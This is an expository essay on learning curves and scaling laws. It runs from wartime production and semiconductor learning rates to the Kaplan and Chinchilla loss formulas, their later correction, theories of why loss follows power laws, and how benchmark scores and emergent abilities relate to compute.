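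A regression that includes both time and cumulative production usually can't separate their effects on cost, because the logarithm of cumulative production grows almost linearly with time. Small changes in the data or the method then produce very different estimates.

American military production in the Second World War avoids much of this difficulty because demand depended far more on battlefield needs than on prices. Output also rose quickly and then fell. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling throughout, as one would expect if they depended on cumulative rather than current output.

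Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three sets of wartime data: monthly labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles, early and late unit costs for more than 500 munitions, and price indexes for military contracts. They regressed the change in log cost on the change in log cumulative output and a constant, which captures progress that does not depend on a product's own output.

| Data | Cost decline per doubling of output, after allowing for time | Share of total decline due to time |
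|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

The researchers estimated a learning rate of 20% for labour hours, the same as Wright's, when they left time out of the regression and compared levels instead of changes. Allowing for time therefore reduced the estimated effect of production but did not remove it. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, concludes that experience and time contributed in roughly similar proportions.

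The three datasets vary in the strength of their evidence. Hours per unit can fall because a plant buys better machines, so some of the gains attributed to learning in the first row may come from spending on equipment. The result for contract prices is fragile because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each category have its own time trend. Some individual histories also differ from the overall pattern. An earlier study of the B-17 bomber found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing once production slowed. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also could not measure military research, which grew quickly during the war.

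If time and production contributed equally to the fall in cost, the effect of a subsidy would be halfway between the effects implied by Moore's law and Wright's law. Suppose cost is falling 10% a year and a subsidy doubles the growth rate of cumulative output. Cost would then fall about 15% a year, compared with 10% under Moore's law and about 20% under Wright's law.

### Learning in chip factories

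In chip making, a physical measure of learning is the yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90% can be defective, and with experience the failure rate can fall below 10%. For years economists used a learning rate of 28% for the industry. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced that number to a government report that compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975 without controlling for anything else.

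Irwin and Klenow studied individual firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM chips between 1974 and 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%. Each additional chip a firm made lowered its costs three times as much as an additional chip made by a rival. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many people at the time thought they did.

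Experience with one generation helped little with the next, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. This kind of learning can therefore explain only a limited part of the long decline in chip prices. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by a factor of nine, and almost no further gain is possible after that. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM became roughly ten million times cheaper in 36 years. Most of that decline must have come from moving to new generations with smaller components. This shift also helps explain why the learning rate estimated from industry-wide data, 38%, is almost twice the rate within a generation.

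More recent evidence gives a similar learning rate but suggests that more learning carries over between products. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a learning rate of about 22% for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry's experience with one manufacturing technology also lowered its costs on others, and knowledge spread strongly across borders. When they ignored that international spread, learning appeared much weaker. They had to infer costs from prices with an economic model, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how foundries compete.

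Learning may also be weaker than these averages suggest. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, found smaller effects after accounting for each firm making several products at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life, as expected if yields approach a ceiling.

Goldberg and colleagues' data end in 2019, before the boom in AI chips. Such a boom could help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's, but purchase prices alone would not be enough, because they include Nvidia's profit margin and reflect new designs as well as manufacturing experience. Rental prices are even less suitable, since H100 rents rose in 2026 while cumulative production of AI chips was growing. A proper test would need to use what each chip cost to make.

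### Research effort behind Moore's law

If new generations of chips account for most of the decline in cost, developing them matters more than repetition in manufacturing. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated the 18-fold rise in semiconductor research that counted against Kurzweil's equations. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, so each doubling needed about 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning.

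A law stated only in terms of time leaves out growth in research effort. Anyone who extends "density doubles every two years" into the future also assumes, usually without saying so, that companies will keep increasing their research as quickly as before.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts grew 34% a year in natural logarithms, and research effort grew 6.7%. If density is a power law in cumulative research, the exponent is about 5. If companies then held their research at its latest level, cumulative research would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Density would rise about 13-fold in the next ten years instead of 29-fold, and about 70-fold in 20 years instead of 850-fold. By the end of those 20 years, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to almost five.

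That calculation has the same weakness as Wright's law. Research and production both grew roughly exponentially over time, so the historical record can't show that research was the cause or that its exponent will stay at 5. Research and production may also be linked, because companies that expect to sell more chips have more reason to pay for research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found evidence of such a link at a chemical company, where the products whose costs fell most closely in line with production were also the ones that had dedicated research projects.

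## Training experiments on how loss falls with compute

Researchers who train AI models can run controlled experiments. They choose how much compute to use, train many models of different sizes with the same methods over a short period, and compare the results. Because little time passes between the smallest run and the largest, any difference in their results must come from the compute or from how the researchers used it. In price histories, the effects of production, research and time can't be separated.

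These experiments usually measure pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting unseen text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of one half, its loss on that token is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model guessing among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens would have an average loss of 2.

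The compute C used in a training run depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of training tokens. Each token takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C is about 6ND.

### Kaplan's power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute in turn, made sure that nothing else was limiting the model's performance, and fitted a pure power law to each set of results.

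| Quantity varied | Range | Exponent of loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | −0.076 | 9,100-fold |
| Training tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | −0.095 | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | About eight orders of magnitude | −0.050 | 1.05-million-fold |

The last column follows from the exponents. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), halving it means multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

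These formulas predict that the loss keeps falling toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that it must level off eventually because text is partly unpredictable. Their own exponents also implied that the formulas would eventually conflict. Under their recipe for spending compute efficiently, the dataset grows only as about C^0.26. According to the law for data, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but according to the law for compute, it falls as C^(−0.05). Beyond about 10²⁴ FLOP and a loss of 1.7, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, though the compute figure is uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. That was far more compute than any run in the study used, but within about two years DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

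### The Chinchilla formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because a writer could have continued most sentences in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for one pass over a limited amount of text, with a limited number of parameter updates. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

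The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation: substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two removable parts of the loss therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, and both shrink at the same rate. With the best split between N and D,

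L = E + K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is a constant. If α and β are about equal, parameters and tokens should grow equally fast, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

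The published constants were wrong, although the advice was sound. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, refitted the formula and got clearly different values for E and β. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

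There had been signs that the published constants were wrong. The range given for one exponent was so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had used 20, which is about what the corrected constants imply.

The same error made two datasets look more different than they were. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, the published formula gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, whereas runs on C4, another collection of web text, suggested 73 billion. With the corrected constants, the formula gives about 72 billion for the original data. The paper also fitted the formula to the C4 runs, assuming that α and β were equal.

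| Fit | E | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve L − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49-fold |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 51-fold |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.08 from its limited data. Gopher's is 2.00, with 0.05 from size and 0.13 from data. Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by less than its smaller training set raises it.

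### What a floor does to the forecast

Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes, while the corrected γ of 0.178 is the slope of only the part above the floor, so the two don't conflict. The slope of the whole loss equals γ multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. It is 0.05 where that share is 28%, and falls to 0.014 at Chinchilla's scale, where the share is 8%.

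The next table starts both formulas at Chinchilla's predicted loss and extends them.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Power law without a floor, exponent 0.05 | Corrected formula with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 1.86 |
| 1 million | 0.99 | 1.83 |

Without a floor, a million times the compute halves the loss. With one, no amount of compute can.

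Hoffmann and colleagues saw the bend that a floor produces on logarithmic axes. The straight lines they fitted separately to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs had different slopes. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and raised the squared error almost tenfold.

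The loss itself doesn't follow a power law, but the part above the floor might. This is difficult to check because nobody can observe the floor. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains that a model's loss is the sum of the text's unpredictability, which is the floor, and the model's own excess error. How much comes from each can't be determined from the loss alone, so one would have to ask people how predictable the text is.

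Researchers therefore estimate E, the floor on loss, by extending the curve. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is large given that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.16 above the floor. Within two standard errors, the removable loss could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.22.

Larger models have not removed the difficulty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) assumes a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has the lowest loss among the study's reference models, at 0.638, so about 7% of its loss could still be removed. The study also repeats its calculations with 0.638 as the floor, which would leave Kimi K2 no room to improve.

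### Testing the power law above the floor

Barkeshli and colleagues compared two fits to the loss, a power law plus a floor and an exponential plus a floor. When they varied the amount of data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. When they varied the number of parameters, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This is a weak test of the power law, though, because an exponential drops to its floor quickly and then stays flat.

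The two-variable Chinchilla formula did less well. When both were fitted to the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, a small neural network predicted held-out runs with almost half the formula's squared error. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each model size, and the exponent for data, β, ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that spread is noise from having few runs at each size, but if some of it is real, the formula's single β is only an average of exponents that vary with model size.

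Many other formulas are available. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists a bounded form,

L = E + (L₀ − E)/(1 + (x/x_c)^c),

where x can be parameters, data or compute. It starts at L₀ for a tiny model, turns downwards around x_c and becomes a power law plus a floor when x is large. Plotted against log x, it is a sigmoid. Another formula in the list, called Farseer, lets both the floor and the exponent for data change with the size of the model.

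*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Ethan Caballero and co-authors, joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

On logarithmic axes, the part above the floor has a slope of −c₀ well below d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants. With enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Its accurate extrapolations in the paper's tests, often with few breaks, are better evidence. But like the broken exponential that Nagy and colleagues fitted to hardware records, it cannot be used to predict a break that lies beyond the data.

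Recent tests of extrapolation have had mixed results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) keeps separate exponents for parameters and data but lets the two interact, as Kaplan's combined formula did. On one collection of runs, this cut the error in the most distant forecasts by 6% when fitted to the full grid of model and data sizes, and by 84% when fitted to an L-shaped selection from the grid.

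In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much forecasts can differ when the fits are equally good. They took four published series of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula by the usual method, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

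Part of that spread came from poor fitting, since the usual method's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting would not always help. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that disagreed by a factor of 75 even though both had errors within 1% of the minimum.

These factors are large because the curve is so flat. At 300 times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected formula gives a loss about 0.06 above the floor. A forecast 0.06 higher than that would overstate the total loss by only 3%, but its estimate of the compute needed to reach that loss would be off by a factor of 49. Scaling laws can therefore predict a larger model's loss quite accurately and still predict poorly how much compute a given loss will take.

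### Choices that change the exponents

Researchers make many small decisions before they arrive at a scaling curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a quantitative law. Only 19 provided analysis code, and 23 did not describe how they did the fit. Of the papers that gave the number of data points, most used fewer than 50.

Li and colleagues then varied the decisions one at a time, using their own runs and two existing datasets. Dropping their largest models greatly changed the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters, and so did training every model with the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The fit also depended on where the search for its constants began. When the search started from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, it returned nearly the same values, although a wider search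 found a better fit to the same runs.

The definition of N also matters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the "embedding" parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. One of their smallest models had two layers and a width of 128, which gives about 390,000 parameters without the table. With 50,257 possible tokens, the table adds another 6.4 million. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only about 5%. From the small model to the large one, N grows about 3,750-fold by Kaplan's count and about 225-fold if the table is included. Since the losses are the same under both counts, fitting them against N gives different exponents.

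Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann in models with only two layers by counting parameters with and without the embeddings. When they included the embeddings, the best model size and amount of data grew about equally fast with compute. When they left the embeddings out, the best model size grew as C^0.74, where C is compute, close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's use of the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which gave short runs a higher loss than they could have reached. Both causes probably contributed.

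Exponents also depend on the training text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models on real text and on simplified versions of it. The exponent for parameters was about 0.5 on real text, 0.55 on text written by a one-layer transformer, and 0.98 on the simplest text, in which each token depended only on the one before. The loss above the floor therefore fell faster with model size when there was less structure to learn. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout.

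Choosing the data carefully might change the shape of the curve. As a randomly chosen dataset grows, most new examples resemble ones the network has already seen, so each adds less than the last. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and co-authors studied networks that classify images and showed that error can in theory fall exponentially with the size of the dataset if examples are ranked by how much the network learns from them and only the best are kept. In their experiments error fell faster than a power law, though this requires a good ranking and a large pool of examples. Developers of language models also filter their text heavily, so a power law measured on one fixed mixture of data may not describe what they could achieve by improving the mixture.

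### Why the loss might follow a power law

Eric Michaud and co-authors proposed in 2023 that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, some of which text calls for far more often than others. Suppose that the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), and that a model with N parameters has room for the n most common skills, where n is proportional to N. The remaining loss comes from all the skills it hasn't learned. Adding up their frequencies gives

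Σ k^(−(1+s)) over k > n ≈ n^(−s)/s.

The loss above the floor is then a power law in N with exponent −s, because the text already contained a power law.

Under the same assumptions, if a model must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the number of skills it learns from D tokens is proportional to D^(1/(1+s)), and the loss falls as D^(−s/(1+s)). With s = 0.35, the exponent for data should be about 0.26. Hoffmann and colleagues' original estimate of 0.285 was fairly close to that, but the corrected estimate is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, so the simplest version of the theory looks wrong for these runs.

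*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers a geometric explanation. A model represents each feature of the text, such as a topic or a grammatical role, as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. Text has many more features than the model has dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, the model also picks up a faint false signal from the others. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference causes most of the removable loss, doubling the width halves that loss, largely regardless of how common each feature is.

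Comparing this with experiments requires converting width (m) into parameters (N). By Kaplan and colleagues' count, a transformer has about 12m² parameters per layer. If developers add layers in proportion to width, N grows as m³ and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). This exponent of one third is within one standard error of the corrected α of 0.348. The agreement depends on the number of layers growing with width, because with a fixed number of layers the exponent would be one half.

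Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the training data do not. They drew a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, generated sequences by wandering along the links, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law, but the loss above the floor still did, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power-law scaling therefore doesn't require power-law data, which supports an explanation like superposition. But the geometry of superposition can't fully explain the scaling, because the exponent for parameters changed so much when the same kind of model was trained on simpler text.

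*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data from two measured properties of language, one of which is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as more of the preceding text is known. Measuring this directly would take far too much text, so the study estimates it from the losses of a trained language model. The prediction is therefore not fully independent of the experiments it explains. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents may not be universal and that the power-law form could itself be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

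### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these laws should discourage people. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows even as a high single-digit power. Ord points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the previous model, and concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He adds that Chinchilla's curve bends, which makes its scaling worse than a power law.

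The 20th power depends heavily on how Ord measures accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested a thought experiment that shows the problem. If someone added random tokens to every test passage, the loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove. Accuracy as Ord measures it would drop, and the compute needed to double it would rise sharply, although the models would be no worse. Real text is also partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor, and distance from that floor is a fairer measure. Such a floor would produce the bend that Ord noticed. With the corrected constants, compute still grows steeply, as roughly the 5.6th power of accuracy measured from the floor.

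A small drop in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in a hundred requires difficult reasoning, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer there from 5% to 37%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, which lowers its average loss by only 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues similarly wrote that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Whether a particular drop in loss brings such a gain depends on which tokens the model predicts better, and the only way to find out is to test it on particular tasks.

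Ord accepts much of this. Forethought's essay allows that the practical and financial value of AI may grow much faster than measures of quality. If so, developers could sensibly keep paying for more compute. Ord also considers progress per unit of resources poor but progress over time impressive.

Because the removable loss follows a power law in compute, it falls exponentially with time when compute grows exponentially. The same substitution turns Wright's law into Moore's. Halving the removable loss takes about 49 times the compute. A developer with a fixed budget, relying only on hardware whose price-performance doubles every two years, would need about 11 years to reach that level. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that developers were increasing training compute fourfold each year, and at that pace halving the loss takes 2.8 years. Most of the faster rate comes from spending more, so it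 would last only as long as spending kept growing.

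## How task performance rises with compute

Developers cannot tell from a falling loss which problems a model can solve. A common rule of thumb is that ability grows as the logarithm of the resources used. In 1999 Theo Claasen, chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that the usefulness of a technology is the logarithm of its technical performance. If performance grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, usefulness rises by only a constant amount each year.

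Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim about AI in February 2025, writing in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what goes into training and running it. He meant mainly data, training compute and inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer questions. He added that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. If value were exponential in intelligence, it would follow a power law in resources. Super-exponential value would eventually grow faster than any power of resources, but the post gives no data to support such a strong claim.

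Testing a logarithmic law requires first choosing a scale for ability. Under Claasen's law, doubling the usefulness of 128 megabytes of memory takes 128 times as much memory if one counts in megabytes, but 131,072 times as much if one counts in kilobytes. "Twice as useful" therefore has no fixed meaning on a logarithmic scale. Under the law, however, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of usefulness, whatever the unit.

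### Chess, weather and other older software

The Elo rating is a well-established measure of chess skill. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiled records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ratings rose by 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. That is about 73 points per doubling, enough for a program to score 60% against a version with half the computing power. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue had estimated a similar gain of 200 points per tenfold increase.

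Chess programs improve logarithmically with compute when measured by Elo rating, but by a power law when measured by the ratio of the two players' expected scores. A tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies that ratio by about four, so the ratio grows as compute to the power 0.6.

The rating behaves like a logarithm of compute because of how these programs search. If a player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means a million. Search depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of positions evaluated. If each extra move of depth adds about the same number of rating points, the rating also grows with the logarithm of compute.

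Thompson and colleagues fitted straight lines to performance against the logarithm of computing power in four other fields. The third column of the table shows the extra computing required for a given improvement, calculated from the slopes of those lines.

| Task and measure | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Computing needed for a given gain | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
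| Chess, Elo rating | +242 points | 2.6-fold for 100 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go, Elo rating | +246 points | 2.5-fold for 100 points | 104 | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts three days ahead, average error | −0.33°F | 1,100-fold for 1°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding, match to the real structure (0 to 100) | +6.7 points | 31-fold for 10 points | 5 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells, success rate | +43 percentage points | 1.7-fold for 10 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

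The last two rows are weak evidence. Of about 200 publications on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but had usable data for only one, BP. They estimated that without more computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. But BP's computing power grew almost exponentially, so its logarithm rose almost linearly with time. This makes the effect of computing hard to separate from the effect of easy sites running out, and Wright's law has a similar problem.

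Better programs also account for some of the gain in every field. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue reached that level several years later with far more computing power. A regression of rating on computing power alone includes any simultaneous software improvements in the estimated effect of hardware. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields run experiments showing that more computing helps, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its exact size.

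The data are also not enough to tell whether the curve is a logarithm or a power law. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws too, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11 in size, and in most fields these explained about as much of the variation as the logarithms did. For three-day temperature forecasts, the logarithm explained 94% of the variation and the power law 92%. Both fits give an error of about 3°F at the computing power of 2017, but with a million times more, the logarithm predicts 1.0°F and the power law 1.9°F. With about a billion times more, the logarithm predicts no error at all, which is impossible.

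### Why benchmark scores look logarithmic

The usual measure of a language model's ability is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Because a score cannot exceed 100%, it can rise with the logarithm of compute only over a limited range of compute, though that range can be wide enough for the relationship to look like a law.

Let c be a model's training compute relative to Chinchilla's, and let u be its loss above the floor. With the corrected Chinchilla constants,

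u = 0.16·c^(−0.178).

Now suppose that the score S on some benchmark is a sigmoid in the loss:

S = 1/(1 + e^(20(u − 0.16))).

The constants 20 and 0.16 in the sigmoid are invented for this example and give Chinchilla a score of 50%.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss above the floor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.363 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | 17% |
| 0.32 | 0.196 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.160 | 50% |
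| 3.2 | 0.130 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.106 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.070 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 91% |

From 0.1 to 3.2 times Chinchilla's compute, each 3.2-fold increase adds between 14 and 17 points, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The algebra shows why. Near c = 1, the power law is approximately u = 0.16·(1 − 0.178·ln c), and the middle of the sigmoid is approximately S = 0.5 − 5(u − 0.16). Substituting the first into the second gives

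S ≈ 0.5 + 0.142·ln c,

or about 33 points per tenfold increase in compute. Someone who extended that line would predict a score of 116% at 100 times Chinchilla's compute, where the true curve gives 86%. Even unlimited compute would give only 96% in this example, because the loss cannot fall below its floor.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that real scores fit a similar curve. It used results from about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute fit this top-2% score about as well as a more flexible curve did. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the score was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, but 54% on hard competition mathematics.

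The boundaries fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models scored higher than the boundary for the same pretraining compute, so compute alone does not determine the score. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both covered, so their test shows that the relation was fairly stable over time, but not that it can predict the scores of models trained with more compute. They also did not compare the sigmoid with a straight logarithm.

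### Sudden jumps

The smooth curve in the example starts out almost flat. On some benchmarks, small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and co-authors, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

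In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises their argument that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

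| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Over equal steps in the first column, the second column barely changes and then rises sharply. Researchers who record only fully correct answers would miss most of the early progress.

Some jumps in performance remain even when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports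 that when researchers repeat the same training with different random starting points, the results can fall into two separate groups, so a smooth average can hide a jump in each run.

All-or-nothing scoring creates some of the jumps, but others remain under a better measure. Even when performance rises at a threshold in loss, the rise may still look gradual when plotted against compute, because loss falls so slowly. In the example above, reducing the gap between the loss and its floor from 0.24 to 0.13 took 32 times the compute. The flat stretch before the threshold makes forecasting difficult, because scores at chance level give almost no information about where the rise will begin.

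### How often larger models behave as predicted

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, was too noisy to follow, showed no trend, or stayed flat before improving suddenly.

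The 39% depends on a strict definition. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. They put sigmoids in the breakthrough group because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its early part. The smooth curve in the worked example would therefore count as irregular. But tasks on which larger models did worse or showed no trend would be irregular under a looser definition too.

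They also found that the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test, such as the number of answer choices, also mattered. Scores on a set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer choices.

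Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted accuracy directly to training compute and concluded that accuracy scales predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability across different model designs, as long as the training data stay the same. This would explain some of the reversals that Lourie and colleagues saw, since they compared models trained on different data.

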